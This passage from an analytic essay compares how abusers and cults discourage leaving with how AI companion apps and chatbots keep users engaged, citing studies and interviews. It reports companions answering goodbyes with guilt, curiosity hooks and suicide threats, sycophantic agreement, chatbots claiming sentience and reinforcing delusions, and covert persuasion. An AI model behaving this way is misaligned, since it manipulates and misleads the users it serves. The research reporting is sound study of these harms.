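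Yet people also protest when a council closes a library, and Coca-Cola's customers objected loudly to New Coke although the original hadn't trapped them. A protest shows that people expect to be worse off, but this may be because they would lose a benefit (S), find the break painful (C) or have nothing as good to turn to (a low O). Only the last two make it hard to leave something that has stopped being good for you.

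Users' explanations are not reliable evidence either. Many protesters said newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested this by scoring 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. The three models' empathy scores were statistically indistinguishable. The later models were better at recognising a crisis, but their advice was less safe. In a scenario about a child's self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the danger early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

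The protesters may have been right. The test did not include the full GPT-5 model that had replaced GPT-4o, and a model can score well on empathy without feeling familiar to its users. Familiarity may have been what people missed. But the result shows that users can fight to keep a model that is worse at noticing when they are in danger, because they feel the loss of its manner immediately and may never learn which crises it would have overlooked.

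Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) may also help explain the protest. Lai argues that people turned to voice because exit seemed impossible, since they couldn't take a companion that existed only inside ChatGPT to a competitor. Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, which fits Lai's argument. But the hashtag could also explain the low figure, because people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

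OpenAI gave way in August but not in February, although Wu found that posts peaked around the February retirement. By then most users had moved to newer models, so losing the protesters would have cost OpenAI little. The company had also given two weeks' notice and added ways to adjust the newer models' warmth, which may have satisfied people who would otherwise have protested. Posting declined over the following weeks but didn't stop. People who went quiet may have recovered, given up or rebuilt the companion somewhere else, and Wu's data don't show which.

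## What happens when someone tries to leave

Someone who leaves can lose a home or a shared history even if the influencer does nothing. The influencer can also respond to an attempt to leave by making staying look better or leaving look worse, and abusive partners often do both.

### Pleas, promises and threats of suicide

After Khalida's husband threw her out at knifepoint, she turned to her parents, whom she had not spoken to for 13 years. She recalls in Socialcaretalk's *Why women couldn’t ‘just leave’ a violent or abusive partner* that he then began phoning them, telling them that they were wonderful people, that he was sorry not to have known them sooner and that he had only been angry. Her parents, who already opposed a divorce, pressured her to go back to him, and she did.

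Other abusers make promises to the woman herself. In interviews for *Don't You Love Me?*, one rural woman recalled her partner asking what would bring her back and offering to go to counselling. Another person's former partner emailed two or three weeks after a restraining order expired to ask if they could be in touch again. A promise makes staying look more valuable but commits the abuser to little, because he can break it once she is back.

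Recorded phone calls give an unusually direct view of how such appeals work. In *Meet me at the hill where we used to park*, Bonomi, Gangamma and colleagues (2011) analysed calls from men in a Washington State jail to the women they were accused of seriously assaulting. In all 17 couples studied, the woman decided to take back what she had told the police. Many of the women began by insisting on what had happened. The man's description of his own suffering, such as his depression, the conditions in jail or how much he missed his children, did most to change their minds.

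One woman was threatening to tell the police about earlier violence when the man threatened suicide and asked whether he could say goodbye. Her tone changed at once, and she spent the rest of their calls calming him and promising to help get him out.

Only one of the 17 men directly threatened the woman. Fear probably played a larger part than this suggests, because an automated message at the start of every call warned both people that the jail was recording them. A man who had already broken a woman's bones may not have needed to make a threat aloud. Bonomi and colleagues had no calls from couples in which the woman stood by her account, so they couldn't tell whether appeals for sympathy are just as common when they fail.

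Several women resisted the men's persuasion better when a friend or relative was with them during the call, although all eventually gave in. This fits Lofland and Stark's observation that friends and relatives matter most when they are nearby and know what is going on.

Stalkers who are the victim's current or former partner also seem more likely to threaten suicide than stalkers who were never the victim's partner. Jarutienė, Laurinaitytė and colleagues found this difference in a survey of 1,517 adults, 102 of whom said that a current or former partner had stalked them (*Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania*, 2025). Such a threat makes leaving harder because the victim may feel responsible for a death if she goes.

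### The danger after separation

Ana's husband had punished her for seeing friends. After she separated from him, he went through her phone bill, rang the people she had been calling and decided that she was sleeping with a friend of his. He phoned to say he was coming to kill her, and arrived at three in the morning, shouting and waking the children. After he broke a court order to stay away, she moved to a refuge. Yasmin, another of the women in Socialcaretalk's interviews, said that the "real abuse" began after she got away, when she had three children and no money and was constantly afraid that her husband would find her.

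*Post-separation abuse* (Spearman, Hardesty and Campbell, 2022) reviews 140 publications on what abusive people do after a relationship ends. Besides stalking and violence, it describes men who withhold child support, file repeated lawsuits or threaten to take the children. Shared custody can let a man keep access to a woman who has left him, because she has to meet him or write to him about the children. In some studies, as many as 90% of women who had left an abusive partner reported further harassment, stalking or abuse.

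Some frequently cited figures exaggerate the effect of leaving. One American survey found that partner violence was 30 times as common among separated women as among married women. But as Spearman and colleagues point out, surveys like this often can't show whether the violence came before or after the separation. Violence makes women leave, so separated women would report more of it even if it always stopped the day they left.

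The best evidence on killings comes from *Risk Factors for Femicide in Abusive Relationships* (Campbell, Webster and colleagues, 2003), which compared abused women who were killed with abused women who survived. Campbell's team interviewed people who had known 220 women killed by a partner or former partner in 11 American cities. They also interviewed 343 women from the same cities who had survived recent physical abuse or threats with a weapon. The table shows the odds of being killed relative to women who had not separated and whose partners were not highly controlling, adjusted for other differences.

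| | Had not separated | Had separated after living together |
|---|---|---|
| Partner not highly controlling | 1 | 3.1 |
| Partner highly controlling | 2.9 | 9.0 |

Separation roughly tripled the odds in both rows, but tripling a higher risk adds more danger. If 1 in 10,000 women in the lowest-risk group died over some period, leaving would raise the risk from 1 to about 3 in 10,000 for a woman whose partner was not highly controlling. For a woman whose partner was highly controlling, leaving would raise it from about 3 to about 9 in 10,000.

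Two things could inflate these estimates. Some women leave because the violence is getting worse, so the danger may have been rising anyway. A murdered woman's relatives may also remember her partner as more controlling than she would have described him. Still, the timing of the killings suggests that separation itself matters. The Justice Gap reports figures from the Femicide Census, a record of British women killed by men. Partners or former partners killed 888 women between 2009 and 2018, and at least 43% of these women had left or were leaving. Of that group, 38% died within a month of separating and another 51% during the following 11 months. Most of these deaths therefore occurred within a year, and the first month accounted for about eight times as many as an average month in the rest of that year.

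Most separations involve no physical violence. Molina, Wagner and Kreyenfeld (2025), in *Women’s economic independence and physical intimate partner violence (IPV) during separation*, studied 786 separations in a German survey that follows the same people every year. In 17% of them, the woman said her partner had used physical force in the year before the separation. Among mothers with little education, the share was about a third for those without a job and 18% for those who had worked the year before. The women with the worst alternatives to staying were therefore the most likely to face violence around the time they left, although the survey can't show that having a job protected the others.

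### Why influence should intensify at the point of exit

Pleas and threats take effort and can drive people away, so an influencer has reason to save them for when they are most likely to make a difference. Suppose the influencer values keeping access to someone at 100 points and counts the effort and annoyance of a plea as a loss of 5. Each plea prevents one in five departures. On an ordinary day, when the chance of a departure is 1%, a plea gains only 0.01 × 0.2 × 100 = 0.2 points, far less than the 5 lost. Once the person says they are leaving and the chance rises to 90%, the same plea gains 18 points.

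We can therefore predict that any influencer that benefits from access, including a company that runs an AI companion, will exert the most influence when the target signals that they are about to leave. The influencer doesn't have to calculate the benefit. A man whose partner is about to leave may plead because he panics, find that it works and plead again the next time.

The cases in this section differ from ordinary pleading because the pressure continued, or turned into threats, after the woman had made her wishes clear. Pleading alone does not show that a relationship is coercive, since a loving husband might also beg his wife to stay.

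Groups can try to win people back by pleading or by withholding contact. The kind of shunning Claire went through begins when someone leaves and ends if they return, but it works only on people whose friends and relatives are in the group. The Unification Church's high turnover suggests that its efforts to keep converts usually failed.

Leaving a chat is a much smaller step than leaving a marriage or a religion, and someone who says goodnight to an AI companion usually means to come back. But the goodbye is still "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", as Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*.

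### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched conversations from three sources for 60 common farewells, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general-purpose chatbot, contained one, as did about 12% of conversations with two newer AI companions. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. Longer conversations contain more words that could match the list, which may explain some of the rise, but people who have chatted for an hour may well also feel that it would be rude to leave without saying goodbye.

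The researchers then tested six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with a companion, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, starting afresh each time, and two people checked the 1,200 replies for emotional manipulation.

On the five companion apps where manipulation was found, 37.4% of replies to users who tried to leave were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. There were six manipulative tactics, and some replies used more than one.

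| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss (a curiosity hook) | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
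| Restraining the user | The companion grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

The most common tactic, saying something like "You're leaving already?", is also the most innocent, since a friend might say the same at the end of a pleasant evening. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure how often people say such things to each other. Even excluding that tactic, at least a quarter of the replies on these five apps used one of the others.

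Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. We can't tell from this one app why the others produced manipulative replies, because Flourish differs from them in its purpose, business model and characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters shown on the screen, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might plead without any instruction from the company.

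The audit measured how companions responded to goodbyes, but not how often they pleaded or pressed for answers at other times. Testing the prediction requires that comparison, because if a companion does these things just as often in the middle of a conversation, its behaviour at the end is not a response to the user leaving. A better test would also count the same tactics in replies to ordinary messages.

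### What made people keep talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built using GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. They received a small payment for any extra time, but didn't know about it beforehand.

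| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Implying that leaving would hurt Jessie | 0.93 | 42 |
| Suggesting that the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraining the user | 1.59 | 63 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 |

All five tactics kept people talking for longer, and the most effective one added about three messages and 82 seconds. The study became known for finding that manipulation increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, but that multiple is large mainly because people who received an ordinary goodbye hardly wrote anything.

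People seemed to stay out of curiosity rather than because they expected to enjoy it. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared an ordinary goodbye with the curiosity hook, which holds back a piece of information that the user can most easily get by asking. Participants' ratings of how much fun they had expected from continuing averaged about 57 out of 100 in both groups. Curiosity averaged about 68 after the hook and 51 after an ordinary goodbye. The hook worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't require much of a relationship.

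In the first experiment, the manipulative replies also made some people angry. Angrier people wrote more messages and more words but did not stay significantly longer. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people push back when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom, in this case by telling the chatbot off. When Jessie begged one person not to leave, the person replied, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

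Guilt did not explain any of the effects. This is unsurprising, because participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes and had little reason to feel responsible for it. The result is weak evidence of how guilt affects someone who has spent a year looking after a companion.

Even curiosity may explain less than it seems to. In the second experiment, the statistical analysis attributed only about 0.3 of a message and seven seconds of the hook's effect to curiosity. That is less than a tenth of the total effect, if the total was about as large as in the first experiment. People rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, so the ratings may be too crude to capture a moment of curiosity. Or many people may have asked Jessie what it wanted to say just because that is the usual reply to such a remark.

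Ordinary manners do seem to matter when someone tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which participants had written at least one more message after a manipulative reply. About 43% of them answered politely, and 75% said again that they were leaving. Courtesy was common even among people whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm. One of them offered to come back "after 8:00 pm". These people weren't trapped, but someone who feels obliged to answer each plea gives the companion another chance to plead.

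### Longer sessions or longer relationships?

A tactic that keeps someone in a conversation for another minute might make them less likely to open the app the next day. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called the companion "clingy" and "possessive". One wrote that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left.

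In their final study, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. Intention to quit averaged 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply. It averaged 74 when the companion restrained the user, 70 when it implied that leaving would hurt it, and 60 when it pressed for an answer. The averages when the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon (48) and when it used the curiosity hook (43) did not differ clearly from the average for the neutral reply.

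Aggressive tactics could therefore easily lose a company more usage than they gain. Suppose someone uses an app for 20 minutes a day and would keep it for 26 weeks without such tactics. In the experiment, restraining the user added 47 seconds to a session, or about 4% of 20 minutes. Even if the tactic added that much every day, it would reduce the person's total time on the app if it made them quit more than a week early.

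The curiosity hook is more worrying because it held people longest without making them more likely to say they would quit. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data suggest that they partly detect it, since they rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but apparently not enough to put them off. The neutral reply was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have hidden a small negative effect of the hook.

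None of these studies followed anyone beyond a single conversation, so they show that companions can delay the end of a session, but not that the tactics bring people back over the following weeks. People who imagine using an app also can't tell us how real users would behave after hearing the same hook for the thirtieth time. The hook might stop working once users learned that the companion never had anything important to say, or they might start fewer conversations because they had learned that ending one takes effort.

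A company could test whether curiosity hooks are self-reinforcing by randomly giving some users plain goodbyes and others hooks, then comparing how often they returned over several months. If the hooks are self-reinforcing, users who get them should come back more often without finding the conversations more enjoyable or useful.

### Companions that plead, quarrel and call users back

Evidence from longer relationships is much less systematic. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The participants used a wide range of systems, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT.

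Several companions behaved as if they needed looking after. When one woman said good morning to hers and told him she loved him, he repeatedly asked whether she really did. A student told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when he was busy or his life improved. The student immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation shifted from his tiredness to the companion's feelings.

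Other companions ended nearly every message with a question. A man who had been feeling low told his companion that its words had helped. The conversation might have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe exactly how he felt now and said it had all the time in the world for him. This doesn't fit the prediction that influence is strongest at exit, because the questions put off the goodbye instead of responding to one. The behaviour makes sense for software because adding a question to each message takes almost no extra computation, while a person would be exhausted by pleading all day.

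The clearest case of pressure during a breakup involved a woman whose AI companion had become possessive and told her what to wear. When she tried to end the relationship, he begged her to stay and said he would kill himself if she left. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the character and based him on someone with a mental illness in a novel, so the threat may have come from the role rather than from anything the company intended. The woman hadn't read the novel and had thought he was a gentleman.

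Quarrels could also cost money. One woman's companion would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. She quickly used up the app's free daily messages during these arguments and then had to pay for more. The company could therefore profit from the quarrels, but her account doesn't show that it designed the companion to start them, because the same limit would apply to a long, happy conversation.

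Messages sent after a session has ended are more directly relevant to whether a user returns than anything a companion says at a goodbye. While one woman was visiting the city where her human boyfriend lived, her AI companion sent notifications to her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and adding, "I could be better". She had already started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" in their chats because the companion reacted slightly better to that. She disliked the jealousy, but she was changing what she said to reduce it, much as people do with a jealous partner.

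Dating services used similar messages before AI companions existed. Chen and Hiniker describe notifications that told people someone liked them, which drew them back to the service or persuaded them to subscribe. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the dating company Match Group over this practice. An AI companion's message can be more personal because it can refer to yesterday's conversation, and the companion is always available to reply.

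Chen and Hiniker call such features *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The term usefully separates this kind of influence from older tricks such as hidden fees, but it is harder to apply because the same message can serve both the product's interests and the user's. When the student left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that night, which invited him to return but is also something a caring parent might have said.

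The study also can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online forums and by contacting some who had already posted about their relationships, and the participants chose which chats to share. People with dramatic stories may have been more willing to take part. Not all the companions were possessive, either. When one woman said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that it might be good for her, although it added that she would always have it in the meantime.

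That woman later decided to delete the app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. A 20-year-old man tried to give up another companion app, Kindroid, but couldn't keep to it. He said the companions could wave and move their mouths when they talked, and seemed so lifelike that he felt he had to go back. He didn't mention any pleas or threats from them.

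## How repeated contact changes beliefs

A person may stay or go back without the influencer asking, because of what they have come to believe about life outside. Joanne, for example, feared Armageddon, and Yasmin feared having to beg on the streets. These beliefs are hardest to change when they also shape how the person interprets doubts and critics.

### Bounded choice

The sociologist Janja Lalich belonged to the Democratic Workers Party, a radical Marxist group in California, for more than ten years. Her book *Bounded Choice* (2004) compares the party with Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose leader and 38 followers killed themselves in 1997 because they expected a spacecraft to collect them. Lalich argues that members of both groups made real choices, but only among the options their beliefs left open.

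She identifies four features that together narrow a member's choices. A transcendent belief system offers an explanation for everything and the promise of salvation or a perfect society. A charismatic leader has the authority to interpret it. Systems of control, such as rules and punishments, govern what members do, while systems of influence, such as the example and disapproval of other members, shape what they think they ought to want. A member who has absorbed these beliefs and norms needs little supervision. Under the doctrine, unhappiness is a sign of too little commitment, so an unhappy member works harder instead of leaving. In the model of staying, she compares S with O − C honestly, but her estimates of all three come from the group.

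A simple probability calculation shows how a doctrine can protect members' belief in it. Suppose a member is 80% sure that the doctrine is true. The table shows how confident she should be after different events, given how likely she thinks each event would be if the doctrine were true and if it were false.

| Event | Chance if true | Chance if false | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
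| She has doubts, and thinks a true doctrine would rarely cause them | 20% | 60% | 57% |
| She has doubts, and thinks everyone has them because everyone is weak | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Outsiders attack the group, as the doctrine said they would | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| A flood that the doctrine predicted for today does not come | 1% | 100% | 4% |

She reasons correctly in every row, but the group has changed what she thinks each event is evidence for. Doubts no longer count against the doctrine, and criticism now counts in its favour. A prediction with a specific date is much harder to protect in this way.

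Lalich chose two groups that demanded total commitment, so her study can't show how often beliefs trap people. Many members of one of them, Heaven's Gate, left before the suicides. Lalich later interviewed 65 people who grew up in cults and got out without help from anyone inside or outside. Their beliefs had not stopped them from leaving, but interviews with people who got out can't show how many others never did.

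### What happened when the flood didn't come

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, provides the most famous evidence that a belief can survive a failed prediction. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that a great flood would come on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and their assistants secretly joined the group. They reported that when no flood came, members who had waited together kept their beliefs and began seeking publicity and converts.

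Festinger attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. Someone who gave up a job because of a prophecy that failed can ease the discomfort by deciding that the prophecy was right in some other way and persuading others to agree.

Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available archives. He found that the group had sought converts well before the flood was due. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted, and the group soon broke up. The researchers also interfered by inventing psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. Kelly concludes that the psychologists knew their central claims were false.

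If Kelly is right, the group fits the last row of the table much better than it fits Festinger's theory. Cognitive dissonance has other support, mainly from laboratory experiments, but the Chicago group is no longer good evidence that a failed prophecy strengthens belief. It is also poor evidence of how believers support one another, because several of the apparent believers were researchers.

Beliefs that keep people in groups and relationships are often harder to test than a prediction of a flood. A woman whose husband says she would be miserable without him can't find out whether this is true until she leaves, and if she is miserable for the first month, she may conclude that he was right.

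### What to expect from an AI companion

An AI companion usually has no doctrine to teach, but it can agree with its user about almost anything. If people's beliefs help keep them in contact here too, this agreement should make users trust the companion more and return to it more often. A user who trusts what it says about a quarrel may also start to see a friend who disagrees as unfair. The companion should become more persuasive over time, because the user trusts it more, has told it more and has given it more chances to present arguments.

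Researchers have tested the effects of agreement more directly than those of long access.

### Does agreement bring people back?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often AI models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Each time, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the eleven AI models tested told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

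In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined they had written one of these posts and read an AI reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how people who received the supportive replies differed from the rest.

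| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

These results fit the prediction and suggest how a chatbot's agreement could worsen a person's alternatives to it. Someone who doesn't apologise may lose a friend, and the same conversation has made them keener to consult the chatbot next time. People didn't seem to notice that the supportive chatbot was biased. They called it objective or fair about as often as others did the critical one.

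The experiments measured only what people intended to do. The comparison was also not neutral, because the other chatbot told people that they had behaved badly. This criticism may explain some of the difference, since it could have made people more willing to apologise and less willing to use that chatbot again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by comparing sycophantic AI with a neutral version that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral version did. This suggests that criticism accounted for part of what Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone is not quite the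 same as refusing to make up with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had no AI conversations, while the others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI about personal problems. The researchers chose topics in which the person had done, or was considering, something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that easy approval could do harm.

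People still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic version reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. It also left them slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with them. Similarly, the users described earlier lost interest in human romance without losing any friends.

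People who moved towards asking the AI tended to feel that it understood them, but the sycophantic version had not made them more certain of their opinions than the neutral one had. Feeling understood grew over the three weeks, and faster with the sycophantic version, even though the AI kept no memory between conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues did not randomly assign people to feel understood, so they can't be sure that this feeling caused the shift towards asking the AI. But the pattern suggests that the AI's agreement influences people mainly by changing what they believe about the AI, and much less by making them sure they are right.

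Participants earned a bonus for completing every session, so these results don't show that people return more often of their own accord. When 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, which gives a better idea of what people would choose. Those who preferred it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but not that its advice had been the most useful. This preference gives companies a reason to train models to agree with users.

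There is only weak evidence that being agreed with makes people return more often over time. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a three-week study of how often people asked an AI subjective questions about themselves and their lives. The increase was statistically significant with a sycophantic AI (a correlation with time of 0.62) but not with a balanced one (0.40) or a challenging one (0.55). But a direct comparison found no difference between the three trends, so people may have asked more because they were getting used to asking.

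### How a chatbot and a user can sustain a delusion

In a small number of cases, chatbots have gone much further in agreeing with users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who were reported, by themselves or by relatives, to have been psychologically harmed by chatbots. The researchers used an AI model to label 391,562 messages for features such as delusional beliefs, romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was conscious.

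All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and it claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages. One user brought up articles, and accounts from people they knew, that contradicted the chatbot's claims. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The conversation had led this person to believe that critics were hiding the truth and that the outside world was dangerous, without any group or leader teaching them so.

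Beliefs about the chatbot were also linked to longer conversations. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to declare their love. The AI model's labels are also imperfect, as they matched the majority of human raters on 78% of the messages the raters checked.

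Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed almost the same set of messages in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to find out who was influencing whom. A model in which the user and the chatbot influence each other fitted the conversations much better than a simpler one in which the chatbot only echoes the user.

In the two-way model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, but this effect fades. The *half-life* is the number of turns it takes for the effect to halve. If new delusional messages arrive before earlier effects have faded, the effects add up. The last column, calculated from the fading rates that Mehta and colleagues report, shows how large the effect becomes if every turn contains a delusional message.

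| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Build-up, compared with one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 times |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 4.0 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 4.2 times |

A strength of 1.25 means that a delusional message from the chatbot initially multiplied the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 3.5. The user's immediate effect on the chatbot was much stronger but faded faster.

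Half of the chatbot's influence on people was gone within a single turn, so it was "longer-lasting", as Mehta and colleagues describe it, only by comparison. The delusions lasted because each side's own earlier messages also strongly influenced what it said next. A user who changed the subject for a few messages might find the chatbot still continuing the old story. This loop operates within a conversation, and the model can't show whether it made anyone open the app again the next day.

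If a chatbot's messages become strange slightly before the user's do, that doesn't prove the chatbot caused the user's delusions. The user might have watched a video about conscious machines, which could have made both sides' messages stranger. An experiment would settle this, but assigning people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical.

The same kind of belief appears in a larger set of reports. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm collected by the Human Line Project, a support group that also supplied chat histories to Moore and colleagues. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of these accounts, compared with 18 for religious themes. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly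 endorsed the person's beliefs.

The support group's form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, which may have inflated the lead of this belief in the reports. The form also asked whether the person had withdrawn from others, which may help explain why relatives and friends mentioned isolation far more often than people reporting their own experiences. Everyone in these studies had come forward because of harm, so the studies can't show how often such beliefs develop among ordinary users.

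### Does long access make persuasion stronger?

A chatbot used for months has many chances to change its user's mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot can do this without being noticed. They built an assistant with features such as web search and voice, which American voters used for four weeks. The voters' trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

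The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used an assistant that quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

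| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount said about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The estimate of 1 percentage point is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. It was small mainly because few conversations gave the assistant a chance to bring up basic income. The assistant did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though changes made to the service after five weeks encouraged people to talk about the economy.

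But rarity explains only part of the difference. People in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the intended argument. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for those who heard the argument because they were in that group, which is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the assistant's persuasive effect with repetition. People whose habits gave the assistant the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The effect was larger among people who had given the assistant an opening in the day before the final survey (0.099) than among those who had done so in the previous week (0.059). The two groups differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the effect seems more likely to fade than to accumulate.

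Covert persuasion also made people more likely to think the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations). They didn't use it any less during the trial, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

A familiar assistant can be persuasive when the subject does come up. In the third week, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. A version that presented social media favourably shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than a balanced version did, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This isn't evidence that familiarity helped, because nobody had the same conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

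AI systems can persuade strangers very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' opinions on British political questions in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

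The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This kind of persuasion doesn't require a relationship, so it gives a company little reason to spend months building one before trying to change someone's mind.

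Neither study tested a companion that the user was already attached to. The voters in the covert experiment had used an assistant for four weeks, mostly for everyday tasks. Someone with an AI partner may talk to it every night about their family and whether to leave their job, so it would often have a chance to influence those decisions. They might also take the companion's disapproval personally, whereas few people take an assistant's comments on economic policy that way.

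A proper test would give the same argument to people who had used a companion for several months, randomly assigning whether it came from their companion or from a chatbot they had never used. If long access makes persuasion stronger, the companion should change more minds than the unfamiliar chatbot, and the difference should be larger among people who have used their companion longer. So far, this prediction has failed for occasional covert arguments about politics, and nobody has tested it among people who are attached to a companion.

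### Spiral Personas

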